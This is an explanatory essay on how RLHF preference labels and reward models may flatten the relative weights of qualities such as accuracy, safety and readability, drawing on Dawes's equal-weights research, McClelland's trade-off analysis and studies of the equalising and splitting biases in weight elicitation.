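# Why human feedback can flatten the relative importance of response qualities

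## What relative importance means in human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments about which responses are better. According to the online RLHF Book, it is now one part of post-training, which also includes imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Human judgment matters most where no such check exists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no program can easily verify.

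A person who compares two responses has to weigh several qualities at once. One response may be more accurate and the other easier to read. These qualities do not matter equally, since a wrong drug dose is worse than a clumsy sentence. Human feedback may not preserve such differences in importance. If they shrink somewhere between a person's values and the trained model, accuracy will count for too little relative to readability.

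### From a comparison to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the process in four steps. People called annotators rank different responses to the same prompt. If several annotators ranked the same responses, the developers combine their rankings. The developers then use the rankings to build a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, they adjust the AI model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

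For a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues took prompts that real users had typed into chatbots and had two different models answer each one. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a six-point scale, which ran from one response being "much better", through "slightly better", to the other being "much better". They could also declare that neither response was valid, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, and the dataset holds 40,476 comparisons. The team dropped any comparison that an annotator had marked invalid. For each of the others, it kept the three ratings that agreed most and averaged them, unless even those three were far apart, in which case it dropped the comparison.

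A preference label records which response is better and sometimes how much better. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert shows interfaces ranging from an eight-point scale without ties, which Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude, to a thumbs up or down. Whatever the scale, nearly everyone reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

An example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows how little a preference label records. It comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user had asked who the South African president was. An older model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also longer, more courteous and included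 a caveat. The label would be the same whichever of these qualities had decided the annotator's choice.

To turn labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is a logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Economists use the same formula, called binary logit, to model how people choose between alternatives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the connection.

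Developers often build a reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' labels most probable. Those probabilities depend only on differences in score, so adding 10 to every response's score would not change them.

In the last step the AI model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, pushing the score up without limit tends to exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. In words, the objective that Liu and colleagues give is to maximise

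average reward − τ × distance from the starting model

where the number τ sets how heavy the penalty is. Any mistake about relative importance in the reward model becomes, at this point, a mistake that the training rewards.

### Value as a weighted sum

Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among the things that a reward model compresses into its one number. To ask how much each of them counts, one needs a model that keeps them apart. The usual choice comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options that are good in different ways. In the additive model, the value of a response is

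V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each v is the response's level on one attribute. Each w is the weight of that attribute, meaning how much one more unit of the attribute adds to the total.

In the additive model, a response's score is a weighted sum of its attributes. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference in score between two responses, which is then the weighted sum of their differences on each attribute, so estimating the weights from labels is an ordinary logistic regression. To learn what annotators valued, researchers can therefore rate each response for accuracy, length and other attributes, and regress the labels on the differences. A reward model instead works on thousands of numbers that a language model computes from the text (4,096 in the smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models), and no single number represents an attribute such as accuracy.

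The sum also assumes that how much of one attribute a person would trade for another does not depend on the level of a third. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls this mutual preferential independence. AI responses can violate it. For example, clear layout improves most responses, but in instructions for hurting someone it has no value or negative value. One sign that the assumption may not hold is that people who are asked for a trade-off reply "it depends". A sum is also compensatory, which means that enough readability can make up for any amount of inaccuracy unless somebody sets a minimum level of accuracy beforehand. Still, the additive model is the most common one in the field, according to Parnell and Trainor's *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (2009), and it defines "importance"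 precisely enough to measure.

### Why a weight needs a range

The claim that accuracy matters more than readability is incomplete until someone specifies how much of each is at stake. Most readers would accept a slightly awkward paragraph to avoid a serious error, but many of them would also accept a date that is off by a day if the alternative were a page they could not follow. Their values need not have changed between the two cases, because the amounts of accuracy and readability at stake are different.

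Analysts often ask people how important an attribute is without specifying amounts. Parnell and Trainor object that there is "no mathematical definition of importance weights" of this sort. A swing weight, by contrast, is defined as the value of moving an attribute from its worst level to its best. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of a family buying a car. If all the cars under review score about the same for safety, it should have a low weight in that decision, even though it seems important, because it cannot help the family choose between them. Fischer (1995) states the general principle that, other things being equal, an attribute's weight should increase with its range of outcomes.

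Suppose that a unit of accuracy counts 3, a unit of safety 2 and a unit of readability 1. If the responses in a batch differ by at most one unit in accuracy, one in safety and six in readability, the swings are worth 3, 2 and 6. Scaled to add up to one, the swing weights are 0.27, 0.18 and 0.55. Readability is the most influential attribute in this batch, although a unit of it still counts for a third as much as a unit of accuracy.

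Feedback on AI can easily make a quality look unimportant when the responses differ little in it. Wang and colleagues filtered potentially unsafe prompts and responses out of their dataset, so the remaining responses probably differ little in safety. If safety explained almost none of the variation in those labels, an analyst could not conclude that the annotators were indifferent to it. The same is true of accuracy when two strong models both answer correctly. To compare weights across datasets, an analyst first has to fix the amount of each quality being compared, such as one factual error against one step on a readability scale.

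### Equalising, attenuation and misallocation

The weights are still 3 for accuracy, 2 for safety and 1 for readability, and we assume they are correct. Response A is one unit better than response B on accuracy, equal on safety and two units worse on readability. A gains 3 points for accuracy and loses 2 for readability, so it wins by 1. Three distortions can affect this comparison.

| | Weights (accuracy, safety, readability) | Largest ÷ smallest | A's lead over B | Chance of preferring A |
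|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 3, 2, 1 | 3 | +1 | 73% |
| Equalising, halfway | 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 1.67 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Attenuation, by half | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 3 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Misallocation to readability | 2, 1, 3 | 3 | −4 | 2% |

Equalising the weights means moving them closer together, which lowers the ratio of the largest to the smallest. Choosing A over B gains one unit of accuracy and gives up two of readability, so A wins only while accuracy has more than twice the weight of readability. A loses its lead a third of the way to equality. Halfway there, the weights are 2.5 for accuracy and 1.5 for readability, so A gains 2.5 and loses 3, and B wins by half a point. Other pairs are far less sensitive to the weights. If A were better on every attribute, it would win under any positive weights.

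Attenuation means that all the weights shrink by the same factor. If every weight is halved, A still scores 0.5 higher than B, but the choice is less certain. Hurried or distracted annotators might produce this pattern, because their choices look more random while the relative importance behind them stays the same. This is the mildest of the three problems, since A still comes out ahead of B more often than not given enough labels. In training, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty τ, so a developer can undo it by halving τ, whereas no single setting can restore weights that have moved closer to each other.

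Attenuation shrinks the differences between weights but preserves their ratios. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and readability a weight of 1, halving every weight reduces the difference between them from 2 to 1, but the ratio stays at 3 to 1. Someone who looked only at the difference would mistake this for equalising.

Misallocation means that weight moves from attributes that matter to attributes that are easy to notice. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. In the comparison of A and B, suppose accuracy and safety each lose one unit of weight to readability. The weights become 2 for accuracy, 1 for safety and 3 for readability, and B wins by 4. The weights are as unequal as before, but the largest is now on readability, which matters least.

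Either equalising or misallocation can reverse a choice, so the reversal alone doesn't show which occurred. If only half a unit of weight had moved from accuracy to readability, the weights would have been 2.5, 2 and 1.5, the same as after equalising. But when the most noticeable attribute is also the one that should count most, equalising would lower its weight and misallocation would raise it. The difference matters when repairing a reward model. Spreading the weights apart again corrects equalising, but doing this to the misallocated weights of 2, 1 and 3 would give readability even more weight.

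### Whose weights, and what evidence

In the example, the true weights were given. With real feedback, somebody has to supply them, and Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators might play. If they stand in for the developers, the true weights are the developers' own. If they provide evidence about the facts or about what a community thinks, the true weights depend on those facts or on that community's views. If they hold authority as representatives of the public, it is hard to call their weights wrong, except perhaps where their quick choices differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Instructions rarely make clear which role annotators have. OpenAI asked the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and in Coyne's view an annotator could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community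 standards or a personal sense of the words. A score fitted to many people's comparisons also depends on how the developers sampled and combined those comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* rejects the idea that such a score is a neutral "human preference", and the weights behind it may not match those of any actual person.

The claim to test is that human feedback makes the weights of different attributes too equal, meaning that the ratios between the weights, for fixed amounts of each attribute, are smaller than they should be. Mathematical analysis can show how much accuracy a weighted sum loses when its weights are equal, a question Robyn Dawes made famous with his work on improper linear models, whose weights are not fitted to the outcome. Psychologists have measured weights both by asking people how important each attribute is (stated weights) and by using regression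 to estimate them from people's choices (inferred weights). Formal models of the preference label help determine which differences in importance a comparison can preserve. Studies of real feedback on AI responses come closest to testing the claim directly, and trials of remedies, such as rubrics that score each criterion separately, test whether unequal weights improve the result.

Findings from these fields can be mistaken for support for one another. Equal weights may predict an outcome well, people may state weights that are too equal, and people's choices may favour whatever is easy to notice, but any of these could be true without the others. For example, a proof that equal weights predict well would not be evidence that annotators weigh attributes equally.

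## The mathematics of equal weights

Equal weights are well regarded in statistics, largely because of the psychologist Robyn Dawes. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) distinguishes proper from improper linear models by where their weights come from. A proper model uses the weights that best predict a known outcome, usually found by regression. An improper model can use weights that are set by intuition, derived from an expert's past judgments, drawn at random or all equal.

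Before weighting variables equally, somebody has to choose them and know the sign of each, meaning whether more of it goes with a better or a worse outcome. The variables must then be standardised, which means rescaling each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dawes calls equal weighting without this step "nonsensical" and gives the example of graduate admissions. Serious applicants scored between 500 and 800 on the GRE, an American entrance test, and had grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0, so adding the raw numbers would in effect ignore the grades.

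Equal weights on standardised attributes make a typical difference in one attribute count as much as a typical difference in another, but a unit of each need not count the same. The earlier batch of responses differed by up to six units in readability and only one in accuracy. If the standard deviations are in the same proportion, equal standardised weights make a unit of accuracy count six times as much as a unit of readability. The true ratio in that example was three, so the equal standardised weights would be more unequal per unit than the true ones.

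### Five comparisons

In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared equal weights with other methods in five studies, and Dawes revisited the comparison in 1979. Each figure below is a correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The regression figures are for cases the researchers had not used to fit the weights.

| What was predicted | Judges | Model of each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
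|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

In the fourth study, the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students on a scale from "dropped out of the program in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". Dawes tried to predict these ratings from three things the admissions committee had known: GRE scores, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college was. The committee's ratings correlated .19 with the faculty's, compared with .38 for regression and .48 for equal weights. However, the committee had changed its rating scale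 from year to year, so the .19 is based on only 23 of the students and has a standard error of about .2.

The Illinois result is firmer. Eighty students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, including test scores, college grades and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of .33 with the actual grades, compared with .57 for regression and .60 for equal weights, and none of the 80 students did better than equal weights.

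In the psychiatric study, however, regression was clearly better than equal weights (.46 against .34). The study used the eleven scores of a personality test to predict the later diagnoses of 861 patients. Of the 29 clinical psychologists who attempted the same task, five did better than equal weights and none did better than regression.

The column for random weights comes from Dawes and Corrigan's own experiment. They drew 10,000 sets of weights for each study, fixing only the signs, and on average these predicted about as well as models of the judges. Dawes had argued in 1971 that a model of an expert predicts better than the expert because it keeps the expert's sound principles and leaves out the fatigue and boredom. Because of this result, he took back most of that explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), arguing that if random weights with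 the right signs do as well, the expert's particular weights explain little of the model's advantage.

Equal weights must do better than random ones on average, because they are in effect the average of all the random sets. When each variable carries some information about the outcome, adding them up also lets their separate errors partly cancel. For example, if two uncorrelated variables each correlate .4 with an outcome, their sum correlates .57 with it.

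### Why fitted weights can lose

Surprisingly, equal weights sometimes do better than regression. Regression finds the best weights for the sample, which includes accidents that will not recur. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, adds that a few extreme cases can change the estimates greatly. Equal weights avoid both problems because they do not depend on the sample. They have their own error, but it is fixed, and Wainer shows how to calculate it.

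Suppose the correct weights for two standardised, uncorrelated variables are .6 and .4. Each wrong weight adds the square of its error to the mean squared prediction error, measured as a share of the outcome's variance. Using .5 for both therefore adds .01 + .01, or 2% of the variance. A regression on 20 cases would typically miss each weight by about .16, more than the .1 error from equal weights. With 200 cases the typical error falls to about .05, and regression is the better choice. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) state that, in general, equal weights can predict better than estimated ones when the error in estimating the weights is larger than the true differences between them.

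Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per variable before it does better than equal weights on new cases. The Illinois study had nine students per variable and the psychiatric study had 78 patients, which fits the results. The Oregon study is borderline, with about 18 students per variable in the half of the sample used to set the weights. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes a middle way, a regression with a penalty that pulls the weights toward each other so that they differ only as far as the data justify.

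Preference datasets are often large enough to weaken this argument for equal weights. With the 40,476 comparisons in NVIDIA's dataset, an analyst weighting ten rated attributes would have about 4,000 comparisons per attribute. A reward model that works on 4,096 numbers would have only about ten comparisons per number, but equal weights can't be used there because nobody knows whether each number should raise or lower the score.

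These studies do not show that people drift toward equal weights, because the researchers, not the judges, set the weights equal. If the Illinois judges had given their ten measures equal weight, a model of each judge would have correlated .60 with the grades, as the equal-weights model did. The models of the judges averaged .50. Errors in estimating the judges' weights may explain some of the difference, but the judges probably weighted the measures unequally, in a way that predicted grades less well than equal weights did.

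Dawes's own explanation is that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. This is a reason to collect separate scores, as rubrics for AI responses do, but it doesn't show how to weight them.

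### The flat maximum

Even with unlimited data, equal weights would often be nearly as good as the best ones. Dawes calls this a flat maximum, a term he borrows from the psychologists Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. Predictive accuracy changes little near its peak, so the weights can differ somewhat from the best ones without much loss of accuracy.

How broad it is depends on how the attributes are correlated. Let X and Y be two standardised attributes with correlation r. One person counts Y double and scores every option as X + 2Y. Another counts X double and uses 2X + Y. Each score has a variance of 1 + 4 + 4r, or 5 + 4r. To find their covariance, multiply the two sums term by term. X with 2X gives 2, X with Y gives r, 2Y with 2X gives 4r and 2Y with Y gives 2, which makes 4 + 5r. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

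correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y = (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

*Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) gives a formula for any pair of weights. The last two columns below use it to compare equal weights with unequal ones.

| Correlation between the attributes | 2 to 1 against 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 against equal | 3 to 1 against equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | .93 | .98 | .96 |
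| 0 | .80 | .95 | .89 |
| –.5 | .50 | .87 | .76 |
| –.8 | 0 | .71 | .55 |
| –.9 | –.36 | .57 | .42 |

When the attributes rise together, two people who disagree about which one matters more will still rank the options in nearly the same order. When the correlation between the attributes is –.8, the two people's scores are uncorrelated, and below that they tend to rank the options in opposite orders. Equal weights lie between the two people's weights, so they are closer to each person's weights than those are to each other. All else being equal, equalising two weights therefore does less damage than swapping them.

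A similar result holds for any number of attributes. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* gives a lower limit on the correlation between an equally weighted sum and any other sum with nonnegative weights. The limit is the smallest of the attributes' average correlations, where each average includes the attribute's correlation of 1 with itself. For example, if there are three attributes and every pair correlates at .8, scores produced with any positive weights will correlate at least .87 with the simple average.

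For some ratings of AI responses, changing the weights barely changes the combined scores. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series as NVIDIA's, ratings of helpfulness and correctness correlate at .94. Scores that count helpfulness double would correlate at .99 with scores that count correctness double, so the choice between them hardly matters. Helpfulness and verbosity correlate at only .06, so their relative weights matter more.

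### Why good options trade off

McClelland accepted these theorems but objected to how people applied them. Someone fitting a regression wants good predictions for every case, while someone making a decision wants the best option and needs weights only for the options that could be the best. An admissions committee doesn't need weights to prefer an applicant with a GRE score of 700 and a 3.8 grade average to one with 400 and 2.5, but it does need them when one applicant has the better score and the other has the better grades.

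An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. With any positive weights, a dominated option scores lower than the one that dominates it. The undominated options form the Pareto frontier, where any option that beats another on one attribute is worse on at least one other. With two attributes, the ranking on one is therefore the reverse of the ranking on the other, even if the attributes were positively correlated in the full set. McClelland simulated frontiers ranging from mild to severe trade-offs and found correlations between –.73 and –1. With more attributes the average correlation cannot be so negative (for eight, the limit is –.14), but equal weights can still give a poor estimate of the true values.

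Correlations exaggerate the harm of equal weights, though, as an example from McClelland shows. The options lie on a quarter circle, so that the attributes correlate at –.93, and the true weights are .75 and .25. Equally weighted scores then account for only 12.4% of the variance in the options' true values. But the decision-maker only needs to pick one option. The best option has levels of .95 and .32 on the two attributes and is worth .79. Equal weights lead to an option with .71 on both, which is worth .71, or 90% of the best possible value. Reversing the weights would lose 40%. The maximum loss from equal weights ranges from 8.3% in McClelland's mildest trade-offs to 46.7% in the most severe.

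McClelland suggests using weights that follow the attributes' order of importance, such as 3, 2 and 1. People can often say which attribute matters most even when they cannot say by how much, and these weights usually recover most of the value. The Automobile Club of Southern California had weighted eleven attributes of cars. Of 24 cars, the one that ranked first under equal weights was worth 59 points by the club's own weights, while the best was worth 68. The club's first choice also ranked first under weights based only on the order of importance.

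This matters even when the options are not on the frontier. Suppose that accuracy and readability are uncorrelated and normally distributed across a large set of responses, and a developer keeps the 10% with the highest total. Among those, the correlation is –.71, because a response with modest accuracy is kept only if it is very readable. A starting correlation of .5 would fall to –.33. Dawes knew of this effect from graduate admissions, where the predictors tend to be negatively correlated among accepted students. Better AI models may have a similar effect on the pairs that annotators see, by removing responses that are bad at everything. This does not happen to every pair of attributes. The responses in *HelpSteer2* came from stronger models than those in its predecessor, and correctness became more closely correlated with helpfulness, perhaps because it is such a large part of being helpful.

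### The Denver bullets

Dawes's main example of equal weights in public life is a choice of ammunition. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said were better at stopping a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who studied the dispute, noticed that the policymakers and the ballistics experts were arguing about each other's subjects. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the policymakers named stopping effectiveness, a low risk of serious injury and a low risk to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman then had the experts rate the bullets on each.

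The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The bullet selected this way stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them. The city council and the other parties accepted it. Dawes takes the case to show that the main task is choosing the right variables and adding them up. But he mentions in a footnote that only eight bullets were undominated, and that any weighting rule would have picked one of them. The equal weights therefore only determined which of the eight was chosen, since other weights would also have avoided the bad bullets.

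McClelland reanalysed the ratings of 80 bullets and found that this choice depended heavily on the weights. Stopping effectiveness and low injury correlated at –.98. Whatever the weights, only three bullets could have the highest weighted sum: the one that was best for avoiding injury, the one that was best for stopping, and one in between. Equal weights select the one in between. If stopping effectiveness should have had a weight of .7, that bullet would have only 65% of the value of the best choice.

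The effect of equal weights also depends on how many attributes are listed. The risk of injury and the risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights on all three attributes give stopping effectiveness a third of the total weight and harm two thirds. If the two risks count as one attribute, effectiveness and harm get half each. In McClelland's analysis, a weight of one third is right at the boundary where the winning bullet changes. A rubric with three criteria about style and one about accuracy has the same problem.

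Developers of AI models worry most about such a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model on safety alone and another on helpfulness alone. The first was harmless 90.4% of the time but won only 35.9% of comparisons on helpfulness, while the second was harmless 30.0% of the time and won 68.3%. The choice between them therefore depends entirely on the weights given to safety and helpfulness. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to prompts that leave little room for being both safe and helpful, and they reduced it by rewriting the prompts. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) had 27 models attempt 144 simulated tasks and found almost no correlation between safety and helpfulness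 across the attempts he used for training. But across the models he then trained on those attempts, the correlation was about –.88. Training for both qualities at once produced a model with the same trade-off, even though some of the attempts had scored well on both. Doubling the weight of either quality would therefore change the ranking of the attempts moderately, but it could reverse the ranking of the trained models.

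### Predicting an outcome and deciding what should matter

Wainer's advice is for people who are "interested solely in prediction". The faculty ratings at Oregon didn't depend on the weights Dawes chose, so bad weights would have produced bad predictions of those ratings. In the psychiatric study, equal weights did predict worse. The Denver weights couldn't be tested this way, because statistics about bullets can't be used to determine how much risk to bystanders a police officer's safety is worth, and using equal weights settled that question by default.

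Dawes recommends equal weights in some cases where nobody can measure the outcome. An admissions committee might want students who will reach "professional self-actualization", which it can't define well and won't be able to observe for 20 years. It could still add up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. That is reasonable if the committee believes all three indicate the same thing but has no idea which indicates it best. Accuracy and readability are different because people value them separately, and the reason for giving one more weight is that it matters more.

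Remus and Jenicke objected that correlation is the wrong measure because some mistakes are more serious than others. Dawes answered that most decisions are about ranking candidates, which correlation reflects well. His answer is fair for graduate admissions but less convincing for AI responses, where a score could correlate at .98 with the right score and still rank a readable answer with a wrong drug dose above an awkward but correct one.

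A regression on human preference labels predicts what the annotators chose, so the weights it finds are the annotators' weights. The labels can be mistaken for the missing outcome, but if annotators reward readability too much, the best-fitting reward model will too.

The flat maximum creates a further problem for reward models. Suppose that accuracy and readability correlate at .9 in the responses that annotators compare. The scores from a reward model that counts accuracy double will then correlate at .99 with the scores from one that counts readability double. Both would predict new labels of the same kind about equally well, so developers would need a great many labels to find out which is right. Reinforcement learning, however, searches for the responses with the highest scores. If it reaches responses where greater readability means lower accuracy, the two reward models will give their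 highest scores to different responses, and an error in the weights that barely affected the predictions will determine what the AI model learns.

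## Experiments in which people state their weights

Dawes and the Denver analysts made weights equal on purpose, but people may also drift toward equal weights unintentionally when asked how much each attribute matters. Decision analysts call this the equalising bias. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) classes it as hard to correct, but cites only one study of it in weights and two in probabilities. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) adds that most of the evidence comes from people dividing money among uses or probability among events. An even split is a natural starting point in those tasks, but it may not be when people judge importance.

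### Five ways of asking

Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021) ran the most direct test in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*. They had 146 university students weight the attributes of public transport options and compared five weighting methods.

| Method | What the person does | Equalising bias |
|---|---|---|
| Point allocation | Divides a fixed number of points among the attributes | More |
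| SMART (simple multi-attribute rating technique) | Gives the least important attribute 10 points and scores the others upward from there | More |
| Swing | Gives 100 points to the attribute whose improvement from worst to best matters most and scores the others downward | More |
| AHP (analytic hierarchy process) | Compares attributes two at a time, usually on a scale from 1 to 9 | Less |
| Best-worst method | Compares the most important attribute with the others, and the others with the least important, from 1 to 9 | Less |

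The team also compared flat and hierarchical formats. In the flat format, a person weights all the attributes at once. In the hierarchical format, the person weights groups of attributes, such as time and comfort, and separately weights the attributes within each group. The analyst then multiplies each attribute's weight by its group's weight. The hierarchical format reduced the equalising bias in all five methods, though by different amounts.

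A companion paper, *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022), appears to describe the same task and sample. Students in Tehran considered a fixed journey by bus, rapid-transit bus, taxi or metro. The options differed on eight attributes, including fare, waiting time, pollution and crowding. Each student used SMART, Swing and the best-worst method in random order, so differences between the methods did not come from differences between the students. Nearly all the students studied management or industrial engineering, and they already knew methods of this kind.

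In the paper's example, a person scores four attributes 10, 20, 35 and 70 using SMART, and 50, 70, 80 and 100 using Swing. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of .07, .15, .26 and .52 under SMART, and .17, .23, .27 and .33 under Swing. The order of the attributes is the same, but the largest weight is seven times the smallest under SMART and only twice the smallest under Swing.

At least one of these sets must be wrong, but nobody can check either against the person's true weights. Rezaei avoided this problem in an earlier experiment by asking people to estimate quantities with known values. Under both methods, their answers gave too much weight to the smallest quantities and too little to the largest. This may be because starting at 10 holds the high scores down and starting at 100 holds the low scores up. The formal argument in the companion paper fits this pattern poorly, though.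 It rests on the assumption that SMART shrinks the scores of minor attributes by the largest factor, which would make the weights too unequal. Estimating a quantity is also a different task from deciding how much safety matters.

Methods that produce less equal weights are not necessarily more accurate either. In AHP, people often choose a phrase such as "strongly more important", which the analyst converts to a ratio. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) describes an experiment in which the standard scale converted this phrase to 5 and an alternative scale converted it to 2.33. People chose the phrase about equally often, in 22% of comparisons with the standard scale and 18% with the alternative. The choice of scale therefore strongly affected how unequal the weights were.

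### Starting from an equal split

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) propose that the equalising bias arises because people start by giving every attribute the same weight. They then raise the weights of the attributes that matter more and lower the rest, but stop too soon. In the hierarchical format, they do this first among the groups and then within each group.

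The simplest way to put this into an equation is to assume that the person stops the same fraction of the way short for every attribute. With n attributes,

stated weight = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × true weight

Here λ is the pull of the equal split. At 0 the person states the true weights, and at 1 all the stated weights are equal. An analyst who knows λ can reverse the equation:

true weight = (stated weight − λ/n) / (1 − λ)

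Suppose someone's true weights are .70 for accuracy, .20 for tone and .10 for layout, and λ is .3. In the flat format, an equal split gives each attribute a third. In the hierarchical format, the person first weights accuracy against style, where an equal split gives each a half, and then divides style's weight between tone and layout.

| | Accuracy | Tone | Layout | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
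| True weights | .70 | .20 | .10 | 7 |
| Stated, flat format | .59 | .24 | .17 | 3.5 |
| Stated, hierarchical format | .64 | .22 | .14 | 4.6 |

To correct the flat weights, the analyst subtracts .1 from each and divides by .7. For accuracy, .59 becomes .49 and then .70.

The flat weights alone are not enough to estimate λ, because .59, .24 and .17 could also be somebody's true weights. Two sets of weights from the same person make it possible to estimate λ. The equal split gives accuracy a weight of one third in the flat format and one half in the hierarchical one, a difference of one sixth. The stated weights for accuracy differ by .05, and dividing this by one sixth gives a λ of .3.

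Jacobi and Hobbs asked employees at an electric utility to weight environmental and economic attributes of plans to expand the power system, and collected two sets of weights from each person. The results were consistent with people starting from an equal split and adjusting too little. This is better evidence than near-equal weights alone, because the analysts changed the starting point and could check whether the weights changed with it.

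Correcting a person's weights is harder than detecting the bias. The correction in the example works only if the person has the same true weights and the same λ in both formats. It is also sensitive to small errors. If the person rounded .64 up to .65, the estimate of λ would rise to .36 and the corrected ratio of accuracy to layout would be 9.4 instead of 7.

Marttunen and colleagues report that hierarchical weights varied more than flat ones in every experiment that compared them, as they do in the table. But the hierarchical format can also lead people to give larger groups too little weight. If one group has two attributes and another has five, and all seven matter equally, the larger group should get 2.5 times the weight of the smaller one. People who start from an even split between the groups will give it less than that. Marttunen and colleagues examined 103 sets of weights from real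 decisions with groups of unequal size. In 71% of them, attributes in the smallest group had a higher average weight than attributes in the largest. In about a third, the two groups had nearly the same total weight. An even split between groups would produce this pattern, though some of the weights may have been correct.

### Splitting an attribute

If people start from an equal split, an objective should gain weight when it is divided into more parts. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) had already reported this effect, which decision analysts call the splitting bias. According to a summary in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), 256 graduate business students in Aachen evaluated a future job on three objectives, which the researchers described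 with three, four, five or six attributes in total. The students gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail.

A form for judging AI responses could have the same effect. Suppose a person's true weights are .6 for safety and .4 for style. If the form lists safety and style as one item each, the equal split gives each a weight of .5. If it replaces style with tone, layout, length and wording, the equal split gives safety .2 and the four style items a total of .8. The table shows the weight the person would state for safety.

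| Pull of the equal split (λ) | Safety's weight, one style item | Safety's weight, four style items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .60 | .60 |
| .3 | .57 | .48 |
| .5 | .55 | .40 |
| 1 | .50 | .20 |

Suppose response A has the best level of safety and the worst level of style, and response B has the reverse. A should win by .6 to .4. If λ is .3 and the developer scores the responses with the stated weights, A wins when style is one item but loses by .48 to .52 when style is split into four. Grouping the four items under one heading, and asking for the weight of that heading first, would give the same result as the form with one style item.

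Weber and colleagues explain their finding differently. In their view, spelling out an attribute in detail makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind. People would then misallocate weight toward whatever the form makes noticeable. Anchoring on an equal split would also give the longer list more weight, so the splitting bias alone can't show that people equalise their weights.

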